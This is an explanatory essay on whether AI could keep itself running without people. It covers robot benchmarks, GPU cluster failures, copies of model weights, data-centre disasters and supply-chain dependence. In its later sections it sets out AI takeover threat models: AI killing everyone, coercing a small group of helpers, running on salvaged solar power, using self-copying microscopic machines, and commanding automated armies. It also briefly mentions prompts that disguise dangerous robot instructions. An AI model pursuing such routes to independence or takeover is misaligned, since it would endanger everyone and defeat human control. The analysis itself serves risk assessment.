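The robotics company XDOF tested AI models on real two-armed robots, repeating each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, two tasks no model had managed before. Earlier models had failed the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

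Folding a T-shirt is only weak evidence against Brooks's argument. His essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already noted that a robot can fold shirts and towels without much sense of touch, because it can see how it is holding them and an error of a centimetre or more doesn't matter. A better test would be a task where the fingers hide the object or where too much force breaks it.

### Bodies or software

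Cotra leans towards the view that humanoids are not very useful yet because they have bad brains, rather than bad bodies. The XDOF test supports her view, since the success rate doubled in two months with a new model and the same kind of robot. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a more informal example, in which an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth version was remarkably good, though the arm was ordinary.

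Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many such tests into one index. By its measure, the ability of the best robot-control software increased more than ninefold in three months, after growing 2.4 times in the previous twelve. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in them, but it also says robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

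Playground projects that if the recent pace continues, the best system will within a year complete nine out of ten of the hardest tasks in a leading test, and that each will take minutes and cost about $12. A worker paid $20 an hour who needs two minutes for the same task costs 67 cents. A robot can therefore be able to do a job but too expensive to use for it, though better software might bring its cost down quickly.

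Having people operate the same robots by remote control would help to settle whether software or hardware limits the robots. If a person can load a dishwasher through the robot's cameras and hands but a model can't, the problem is the software. If the person fails too, the robot needs better hands or sensors. For now, software seems to be the main limit on many simple tasks, while hardware limits how long robots can work and how well they can do jobs that people do by feel.

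### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 1,700 people. Factories installed 542,000 that year. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Lee points out that it often makes sense to buy a simple robot that does 90% of a job and have a person bring it the parts.

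Humanoids are much rarer. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, close to Cotra's rough figure of 10,000 a year. If production doubled every year from 13,000 and no robots wore out, the total would pass 100 million in 2037 and a billion in 2041. Lee likewise expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable robots, but he doesn't think a good enough prototype exists yet.

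Short lifespans would make such a large population hard to maintain. If humanoids lasted two years, keeping 100 million in service would take 50 million new ones a year, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes annually. People would also have to want that many. Lee recalls visiting Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and thinking they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still uncommon, even though they had needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that low profits and the human labour needed for maintenance limited the company's growth.

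### Armed robots

An armed machine can kill people even if it is weak and doesn't last long. The small drones that both sides use in the war in Ukraine typically weigh a few kilograms, cost a few hundred dollars and fly for less than half an hour. Their force comes from the explosives they carry. Many destroy themselves when they hit a target, but factories replace them by the million. Ukrainian officials attribute most Russian casualties to drones.

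Most of these drones have a human pilot, who watches video from the drone's camera and steers it by radio or through a long optical fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect. On some drones, software takes over for the last few hundred metres after the pilot has chosen a target, so the attack can continue if the signal fails.

In late 2025, Ukraine's Third Army Corps said that a tracked robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days. Soldiers operated it remotely, and serviced and reloaded it every two days.

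Software can also choose the target. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that a drone had killed anyone this way. In such attacks, people still choose the area and launch the drone, but nobody approves each target. American policy requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not rule out weapons that select targets themselves.

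Other people can also take control of a robot from its operators. Along with its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind published hundreds of prompts that disguise dangerous instructions to robots as ordinary requests. 凤凰网科技 reports that the new model resisted 99.5% of them, while an earlier robotics model resisted 82%. An attacker who can keep trying new prompts needs only one to work, and if the robot is armed, one success could kill someone.

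## How long computer hardware lasts and how software outlives it

The popular argument's third premise includes the claim that a machine's body would last longer than a person's. Most AI runs in data centres rather than robots, so this claim depends mainly on how long servers, the computers that hold the GPUs, last. Servers break down often and can do little to repair themselves. The weights stored on them can last much longer, because anyone with access can copy the weights to another machine before the first one fails.

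### Failures in large clusters

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe how often Meta's hardware fails. A training job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate a single server would run for about 435 days between interruptions, which doesn't sound fragile. But the GPUs in a training job exchange results at every step, so with the usual method one failure stops them all. If each server holds eight GPUs, the job used about 4,000 servers, and the chance that all of them would get through a day was

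(1 − 0.0023)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. On average, something interrupted the job every 2.6 hours.

Hardware accounted for 78% of the interruptions. The leading cause, at 22.9%, was the fast memory attached to each GPU. A memory chip stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, which heat, wear or a stray particle can change. Extra check bits let the chip correct one wrong bit in a small block, but if two are wrong, it can often only detect the error, and the program has to stop. Newer GPUs have more memory that can fail. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, which had less than half as much memory.

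Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits used to be the leading cause of failures at Meta. They fell to fourth place, with 7.4%, partly because engineers began removing faulty GPUs sooner. So the failure rate of a well-run cluster already reflects a good deal of human maintenance.

Salpekar and colleagues found one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. At the smaller job's failure rate per server, there would have been one about every 50 minutes, so each server must also have failed more often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, cites a different estimate of one failure every 30 minutes.

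With the usual method, every GPU then has to go back to the last saved copy of the model and reconnect to the others, which takes up to 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of useful training out of every 18, or 44%.

Meta's engineers raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups of several thousand, called replicas. Each replica trains its own copy of the model, and the replicas pool their changes to the weights after every step. GPUs fail as often as before, but a failure now stops only the replica it occurs in, which makes the whole training run much harder to stop. When that replica is ready to return, it fetches the current weights from the others, contributes a change of zero for the step it missed, and receives the combined change. Each failure now wastes about 3 minutes instead of 10.

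### Faults that a restart can cure

An interruption doesn't always mean a part is broken. Lablup sorts common GPU errors by the remedy they need, and *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) gives examples of physical repairs.

| Remedy | Typical fault | Does it need a person on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | A memory error that the GPU has contained | No |
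| Reset the GPU or reboot the server | A faulty link between GPUs, or a GPU that has lost contact with its server | Usually not |
| Repair or replace a part | A dead GPU board or memory module | Yes |

Estimates of how many failures need only a restart vary widely. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% for 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% for a study of 256 GPUs. The share that needs no physical repair must be higher than either figure, because neither includes faults that a reset would fix. At IBM, the most common fault was a slow connection inside a server, and a reset fixed at least 95% of these.

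Software can carry out restarts and resets by itself, but not always successfully. Lablup studied 12 occasions when a program repeatedly tried to restart a failed training job, usually about every 11 minutes. The program succeeded on four of them. Manual recovery did worse, succeeding 12.5% of the time, but 12 cases are too few to say much about the difference.

Some faults are also hard to find. Meta traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that sometimes produced wrong numbers without reporting an error. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped to enormous values. Engineers spent several hours to several days on each investigation.

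When a GPU board fails at IBM, the manufacturer usually has to repair or replace it. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers as spares so that a job can continue in the meantime, and its staff refill this reserve as they fix broken servers.

### A cluster with nobody to repair it

Suppose that everyone left a data centre and its servers went on running. If a fraction *p* of the working servers fails in each period, the number left after *t* periods is

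*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. For small *p*, half are gone after about 0.693/*p* periods. Meta's 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day include about 1.8 that hardware caused. If each of those removed a server for good, *p* would be 0.0018 per day and half the servers would be gone in about 385 days.

IBM reports that about 2% of its servers crashed in an average month and 5% in the worst. If crashed servers were never restored, half would be out of service after about 34 months at the average rate, or a little over 13 months at the worst month's rate.

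The 385-day figure understates how long the chips would last. Many of the servers would work again after a restart or reset. A few bad machines also cause a large share of the problems. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators kept a server out of a job. Once the worst machines had dropped out, the rest would fail less often than the average for the full set.

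Older GPUs have also lasted well. The Titan supercomputer in Tennessee ran for nearly seven years, from 2012 to 2019, according to *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 19,319 GPUs in its records, and 4,220 of them (22%) had at least one of the two main kinds of failure. The true risk over seven years was somewhat higher, because some of the GPUs were replacements that served for only part of that time. Titan's GPUs used much less electricity than today's and so produced less heat.

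More recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Analysts quoted in Fortune (2025) point out that Google still runs AI chips at least seven years old. Both companies have an interest in showing that their expensive chips last, and both employ people to maintain them.

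If chips were the only limit, an abandoned site could run for more than a decade. Even with a half-life of 385 days, a site with 10,000 servers would have about ten left after ten and a half years, as long as the failure rate didn't rise with age. Ten modern servers can run several copies of a large model.

Cooling or electricity would probably fail long before that. All the servers depend on the same pumps, pipes and power lines, so a single fault in one of these can stop thousands of working chips. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists eight outages that affected the whole of Delta, an American supercomputer. Network problems caused three, file systems caused two, maintenance caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. Some of Delta's GPUs also failed, but those failures caused none of the eight outages.

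Leaks are another danger. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* (Haslam, 2026) reports that a SpaceXAI data centre in Mississippi lost between 19,000 and 23,000 litres of cooling fluid in November 2026. If the site were abandoned, nobody would repair the leak or replace the fluid. *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reports that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from heat, drought or water shortages. An abandoned site would also depend on power plants and a grid that need their own staff. It might run unattended for days or months, depending much more on its cooling and power supply than on its GPUs.

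### What a copy needs

A model can outlive all of this hardware because it consists of information. To preserve one, somebody has to store the weights, a description of how they fit together, the list of tokens and the program that runs the model. The weights take up nearly all the space, and their size in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight.

| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights |
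|---|---|---|
| A small model with 8 billion weights | 16 | 16 gigabytes |
| DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion | 8 | 671 gigabytes |
| A model with 2 trillion | 16 | 4,000 gigabytes |

Even the largest of these would fit on a pocket-sized drive. DeepSeek V3 would take about nine minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer who wants to resume training must also save several other numbers for each weight, which makes the file a few times larger.

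Running the model takes far more equipment than storing it. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a deployment of DeepSeek V3 that used at least 320 GPUs, but it was that large because it served many users at once. The minimum for running the model is roughly enough fast memory to hold the weights and the text being processed. One server in Lablup's cluster has eight GPUs with 192 gigabytes each, or 1,536 in total, so it could run DeepSeek V3 by itself. Such a server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and needs strong cooling, but thousands of organisations own something similar.

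Once the hardware is in place, a model can be restarted quickly. Li and colleagues measured 83 seconds for a full restart of DeepSeek V3 on 80 AI chips. When a single chip failed, they cut this to about 10 seconds by leaving the weights on the other chips in place. The model can even run without some of its weights. DeepSeek V3 divides most of them into groups called experts and uses only a few for each token. When one chip in 32 failed, the model could skip the experts stored on it with very little loss of accuracy.

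The failed chip also loses its working memory of the conversations it was handling. In Li and colleagues' system, another part of the server keeps the text, so a different chip can reprocess it and continue. If a fire destroys the whole server, an agent's unsaved work is lost, even though the weights survive elsewhere.

A stored copy of a model is inactive and lasts only as long as its storage medium. Hard disks often fail within several years, and tape may last a few decades. Hinton's description of digital models as immortal is therefore true of the information only if somebody keeps moving the file to new equipment.

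Extra copies make it much less likely that a model's weights will be lost, as long as the copies fail independently. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year is one in a million. But developers who keep their weights secret have a reason to limit the number of copies, since each one could be stolen. If a developer publishes the weights, thousands of strangers may have copies, and no government could be sure of finding them all. These open-weight models come closest to the popular idea of a machine that can't die.

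### Fires and attacks

People often fail to make the copies that would let software outlive its hardware. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. The fire stopped postal services, digital identity cards and the website for booking cremations. The last of the 709 affected systems came back after 95 days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

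The fire directly damaged only 96 systems. One of them was a storage service for 125,000 officials, and the government lost its entire contents, about 858 terabytes. An official explained in The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* that the service was too large and slow for the usual backups. The lost data was more than 200 times the size of the two-trillion-weight model in the table, so a backup of the model would have been much easier to keep.

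Attackers can damage several sites at once. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and damaged a third in Bahrain. 404 Media reported that firefighters at one of them shut off both the mains supply and the backup generators. Water from the firefighting caused more damage.

AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate buildings and power supplies, so that one accident shouldn't affect them all. In Bahrain the damage spread to more than one zone, and in April the whole region went offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Six months after the strikes, it was still replacing equipment and couldn't say when normal service would return.

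AWS said most customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The owner of an AI model could move it the same way, but would be without the damaged chips for months.

Smaller incidents are common. One company feared it had lost more than 20 years of business records after a fire at a data centre in New Delhi, reported in June 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Even the cloud cannot solve everything* (2026). A public register of data centre fires and power failures lists 8 incidents in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews' *Количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло более чем вдвое* (2026). The rise may partly reflect there being more data centres and closer attention to them. The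 register must also omit many incidents, because 20 a year is very few for an industry with thousands of sites.

### Solar storms

A severe solar storm could affect sites on several continents at once. When a cloud of charged gas from the sun hits the Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors such as transmission lines. These currents can overheat transformers or make a grid's safety equipment switch off. In March 1989 a storm shut down Quebec's grid within about 90 seconds and left some six million people without electricity for around nine hours.

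The wires inside a computer are too short to pick up much current this way, and the change in the magnetic field is far too weak to erase a disk. A storm would therefore probably stop data centres by disrupting the grid, while leaving stored weights intact. Satellites are more exposed. SpaceX lost up to 40 newly launched ones in February 2022, after a fairly mild storm heated the upper atmosphere and increased the drag on them.

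People would fare only slightly better than machines in such a storm. It wouldn't directly injure anyone on the ground, but a long blackout would shut down water supplies, refrigeration and hospital equipment. A large data centre would stop once its generators ran out of fuel, while people can live for weeks in difficult conditions and could start repairing the grid.

### Bodies that heal

The human body is much better than a server at repairing itself. Skin closes over a cut, a broken arm usually heals within a few months, and the body replaces its red blood cells about every four months. Cells also constantly correct damage to their own DNA. The body does all this while it keeps working, and it needs only food, water and rest. Most neurons in the brain's cortex are never replaced, yet they commonly work for 80 years.

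Computers can repair themselves only in limited ways. Memory chips correct single wrong bits, and some GPUs can replace worn rows of memory with spares until the spares run out. But a server can't make itself a new circuit board. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months, and concludes that servers with this problem are "unlikely to self-heal".

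At IBM's average rate, about 22% of servers would crash at least once in a year, while in rich countries only about one 30-year-old in a thousand dies in a year. But a crash is more like an illness than a death, because a technician can put in a new board and the server works as well as before. Doctors can replace a kidney or a hip, but not a brain. Owners tend to retire GPUs that still work because newer ones do more for the same electricity.

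Unlike a person, a model can be backed up. If its server burns down, it can resume on another one with exactly the same weights, but only if someone has already made the chips, installed them and connected the cooling.

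## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

A model can move from one server to the next as long as somebody keeps making servers. People still run the supply chain, from the mines to the data centres, so AI systems that killed everyone today would soon stop working. How long this protects us depends on how much of that work machines can take over.

### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems with enough machinery to keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The machinery includes the chips the systems run on, the industry that produces and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain it all.

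She proposed this milestone partly because people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that equals people at nearly all mental work, already exists. It is easier to picture whether machines could carry on without us. The milestone also bears on her main professional interest, whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too, as Čapek's robots did.

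The definition requires capable machines to be already in place. If an AI knew how to repair a power station but people still did all the repairs, then without them it might lose electricity before it could build the robots it needed. Cotra expects a confusing period in which people still do a few scattered jobs and nobody knows how hard it would be to replace them.

AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Those gains would eventually run out, and the chips would keep failing. If a fraction *d* of *N* chips fails each year, factories must make at least *dN* new ones a year to keep the total from shrinking. With ten million chips and a failure rate of 10%, that is a million new chips a year.

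### From the mine to the data centre

Globaïa's *AI Chain*, an online map of AI's physical supply chain, covers 109 stages in 15 countries. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of those stages.

The supply chain for AI hardware starts in mines. Silicon comes from ordinary quartz, but wafer makers melt it in crucibles made of very pure quartz, much of which comes from around one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Globaïa's *AI Backbone* (2026) reports that a few countries supply most of the gallium and rare earths.

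Some mines are much more automated than others. For its mines in Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains from a control centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, but mechanics still have to service them on site. Neel's *The Planetary Factory* lists very different workers in the same supply chain, such as indebted miners who dig cobalt from the hills around Kolwezi in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and rural migrants at aluminium smelters in China and Indonesia.

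Refineries purify the silicon, and machines melt it, draw it into a single large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. People mostly load, test and repair this equipment, which comes from many countries. According to the Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025), the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan and lithography machines from the Netherlands.

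A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light and come from the Dutch company ASML, whose engineers install and service them in customers' factories. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf. To replace one without people, AI would have to run ASML's suppliers as well as ASML.

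Chip factories are the most automated link. At TSMC's Arizona plant, about 700 sealed pods carry wafers between machines on overhead tracks, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21* (2026), but the site still has around 3,000 engineers, technicians and support staff. TSMC calculates in *An Innovation Pioneer* that packing and unpacking wafers automatically saves 13 million manual tasks a year. Some of the remaining staff can work remotely. A TSMC executive quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Can Control U.S. Plant Remotely From Taiwan With AI Help* said that each plant has 2,000 to 5,000 machines, and that only the equipment engineers had to be on site during the pandemic.

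Chipmakers are now trying to automate maintenance too. Samsung has formed a robot team whose first target will probably be routine servicing, which still depends heavily on engineers (Wang, 2026, *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*). Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, three rival memory-chip makers, are working on a common way to charge mobile robots, as a step towards factories without staff (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). The chargers would work with any manufacturer's robots (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). GlobalFoundries is due to start testing Atlas humanoid robots in early 2027 (Evertiq, 2026, *GlobalFoundries to test Atlas humanoid robots in its fabs*). It is already introducing Spot, a four-legged robot, at its plants.

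These are mostly plans, and they don't show that a robot can service a chipmaking machine. TSMC has also hired many people while automating. Its headcount rose 64%, from 51,000 at the end of 2019 to 83,825, according to TweakTown's *TSMC has 24 semiconductor fabs under construction worldwide, 83,825 employees in total*. A TSMC vice president told the Taipei Times (2024) that five more plants in the Taiwanese city of Kaohsiung would create about 8,000 jobs. Automation seems to have let each plant make more chips without removing the need for staff.

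Construction takes far more human labour. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that each megawatt of new data centre takes about 5 person-years of skilled work, and each megawatt of new generating capacity about 6. At those rates, a site the size of New Carlisle would need about 5,200 person-years for the data centre and 6,200 for the power plants. CSIS estimates that the United States will need between 63,000 and 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030, and an apprenticeship takes four to five years.

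Power plants need fewer people once they are running, though the number depends on the type. An American nuclear plant typically employs 500 to 800 people, while a large gas plant may need only a few dozen, plus the people who supply its gas. Many solar farms have no daily on-site staff. AI that relied on solar power could manage with far fewer people until the electronics that connect the panels wore out, often after 10 to 15 years.

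To keep itself running without people, an AI would also need a way to make robots. *Beyond chatbots* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD, describes a factory near Mount Fuji where robots have assembled other robots since 2001 without lights, heating or supervision. This is the closest thing in industry to machines that reproduce, but the factory only does the assembly. Its owner, FANUC, still employs thousands of people, and the motors, metal and chips depend on many more.

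### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not by early 2036, and possible within five years. Lee thinks the earliest plausible date is 20 years away. The table sets out the positions they took in their conversation.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | More likely than not within 10 years | Under 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10–20% chance of never |
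| What holds robots back | Mainly software | Also hands, balance, battery life and repair costs |
| Best guide to the pace | Growth in robot output and in AI's general ability to learn | The slow spread of delivery robots and self-driving cars |
| How jobs change | Robots with broad training take over whole jobs | Machines do 95% to 99% of a job and a person does the rest |
| What would change the forecast | No progress in general-purpose robots | A rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids |

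Robot production could grow fast enough to fit Cotra's forecast. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière distrust that trend because the numbers are small and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

Precision gearboxes would be the first humanoid robot part to run short, according to one analysis. An electric motor spins fast but with little torque, so each main joint needs a gearbox that exchanges speed for torque. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If the world's entire supply of the scarcest types went to humanoids, manufacturers could build about 500,000 robots a year.

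Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output started at 3 million in 2031 and doubled every year, factories would have made 45 million by the end of 2034. Cotra's ten years would then be long enough to build the robots, but only if they became good enough very soon, which Lee doubts.

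Repair costs determine whether anybody would buy robots in such numbers. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, or $720 a day. But a robot whose elbow fails after one week, as in Lee's example, will have earned only about $5,000 before needing repair. The estimate also assumes that the robot works as fast as a person.

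Lee's main historical evidence is self-driving cars. He recalls that about ten years ago, Waymo's robotaxi software already handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to predict when it would reach 99.99%. Reaching that level meant eliminating 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and nobody could tell how long that would take. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build factories, win regulators' approval and replace most taxis.

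Cotra answers that automation tends to become more general. Programmers wrote separate programs for arithmetic and chess, but AI learned to write code, hold a conversation and answer history questions at around the same time, because companies trained it on a broad range of text. She expects broad training to have a similar effect on physical work.

She also thinks that companies in the AI industry would adopt such machines within a couple of years, because they like new technology and face little regulation. This is more convincing for chip factories than for mines and nuclear plants. Demand for chips is clearly strong. bne IntelliNews' *Taiwan's TSMC building 25 chip and packaging plants this year* (2026) reports that the company usually builds five or six. But so far TSMC has met demand by hiring people as well as automating, much as Lee would expect.

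Robot software has improved quickly since the conversation, which favours Cotra's view. There is much less new evidence about repair costs, on which Lee's forecast depends heavily. Ten years looks optimistic because every part of the chain would have to be ready, but Lee's figure of under 10% within 20 years makes little allowance for progress like that of robots in 2026.

### The number of people AI needs

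Full self-sufficiency would come late, and the danger may change well before then. Cotra would like to know how many people today's AI systems depend on, and to track that number as it falls. She guesses tens of millions, and Lee didn't dispute it. Nobody has counted them, which would require a map like Globaïa's with the number of people and machines at every stage.

Cotra points out that if AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people to keep running, a small group who had been coerced or had chosen to side with it could be enough. A few thousand people might all work for one company or live under one government, whereas a hostile AI could hardly control tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries without anybody noticing.

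Lee doubts the number could fall that far before robots can do everything, because the leftover work is scattered. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole, crawl under a floor to connect a cable, or free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Suppose 10,000 sites each need a person for 15 minutes a day. The work adds up to only about 310 full-time jobs, but if the need can arise at any moment, each site needs someone nearby, which takes at least 10,000 people. Automating 99% of the work would therefore remove much less than 99% of the workers.

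The number of people AI needs can also be a poor measure of people's ability to stop it. A few hundred specialists who service lithography machines could hold up the production of advanced chips by refusing to work, even if AI still needed millions of other people. They would lose that leverage if AI learned to do their work, or to tell somebody else how to do it.

Cotra raised the second possibility when she asked about unskilled workers who wear head cameras and follow an AI's directions through earpieces. Lee thinks this could sustain a whole society a decade or more before robots could, though he believes it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes that people would refuse. Software already directs many warehouse workers by headset, giving them the shelf to go to and the number of items to pick.

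Directing skilled work is harder. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, chatbots did not make beginners competent. Those chatbots couldn't watch the participants continuously, so a newer model with a live camera might do much better, but it would still need tacit knowledge to tell people what to do.

### When people slow the work down

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the route to full automation into stages, according to what would happen to output if people stopped working. Let *Y*(*H*, *A*) be an industry's output with both human workers and AI, *Y*(0, *A*) its output with AI and machines alone, and *Y*(*H*, 0) its output with people alone. Her stages are then:

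| Stage | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *Y*(0, *A*) > 0 | Machines can produce something without people |
| Parity | *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, 0) | Losing the people would do less harm than losing the AI |
| Supremacy | *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*H*, *A*) | Output would rise if people left |

Machines have not reached even adequacy in farming, because they still need people to run them. Yields would probably fall by more than 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without farmers. In chess, machines have reached supremacy. A person who plays alongside a computer program can at best accept all its moves, so the person adds expense without improving the play.

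Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She thinks research is close to adequacy, though AI agents would probably get badly stuck within weeks if they replaced every researcher today. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could learn from much less data than today's, so she thinks they could pick up mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking quickly. Production would then depend mainly on installing enough machines.

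To be self-sufficient, machines would have to make new chips about as fast as their old ones failed. If they made a thousand a year while a million failed, the number of working machines would collapse.

Production supremacy comes well after self-sufficiency. By then, feeding people, keeping them safe and waiting for them would cost more than their work was worth at every stage from the mine to the data centre. Cotra argues that machines this capable would also beat people at any physical task with a measurable result, such as launching a rocket or blowing something up. Every country would rely on an automated army, and she thinks AI systems could then take over easily if they tried. People might still own the machines and give the orders, but threatening to stop work would no longer gain them anything.

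### Microscopic machines

AI might also become self-sufficient without replacing each part of today's industrial supply chain. Cotra suggests that highly intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had designed small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She imagines AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so it would not need quartz mines, lithography or chip factories.

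People who expect rapid change are drawn to self-copying machines because the number of machines would grow exponentially. A bacterium has a mass of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Sixty doublings would multiply that by about 10¹⁸, giving a tonne, and would take seven and a half days at three hours per doubling. Real bacteria almost never grow like this for long because they run out of food, and self-copying machines would need energy and raw materials too.

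Living cells prove that machinery this small can copy itself, but they don't run AI models or build computers. Biologists are a long way from designing such machines from scratch. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, but they had to put its synthetic DNA into an existing cell, and they didn't know the function of about a third of the genes.

Cotra finds it hard to argue that this route is very unlikely. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might require a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. They disagree mainly about how fast a mind far smarter than ours could make discoveries.

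Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* places this kind of technology last. In their account, AI first directs human workers, then machines reproduce without people, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. They also discuss the case for an industrial economy that doubles every week. If they have the order right, AI would first become self-sufficient through robots. If Cotra's shortcut works, AI might depend on the staff of a few laboratories rather than on tens of millions of people, and the work might look like ordinary biology.

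### What dependence protects against

The reassuring argument is that an AI with long-term goals would not kill the people who keep it running. A version published by AI Impacts describes killing everyone as suicide for the AI. Without people, even a very intelligent system would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. It could test them first, but people could notice an AI practising chipmaking or running its own power grid much more easily than they could detect hidden intentions.

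But an AI would not need the whole chain right away. If everyone died, almost all other demand for electricity would vanish, and the world's existing chips and solar panels would be available. One rack of 72 GPUs could run through night and cloud on roughly 1,000 ordinary solar panels and the batteries of about 20 electric cars, not counting the power needed for cooling. Robots that could move and connect this equipment might keep some copies of the AI running for years on salvaged parts while it learned to make simpler chips. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that it overlooked such partial solutions. They would still depend on capable robots being in the right places when people died, so relying on them today would be very risky.

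An AI's dependence on people would also make it harder for it to kill everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI would have to find those survivors after the society that supported it had collapsed. Vermeer's team concluded that AI could cause extinction only if it had that aim, controlled the necessary physical systems, got people to help it and hide what it was doing, and could keep running without people.

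Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that if people had permanently lost control, an AI could take as long as it needed to become independent of them. This is a good answer to the view that an AI's dependence on people offers lasting protection, but it assumes that people couldn't use the delay to regain control.

An AI's need for people to keep it running offers no protection if the AI doesn't care about surviving or wrongly believes it can manage without them. An AI could also help a person who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and that person might not care whether the data centres kept running.

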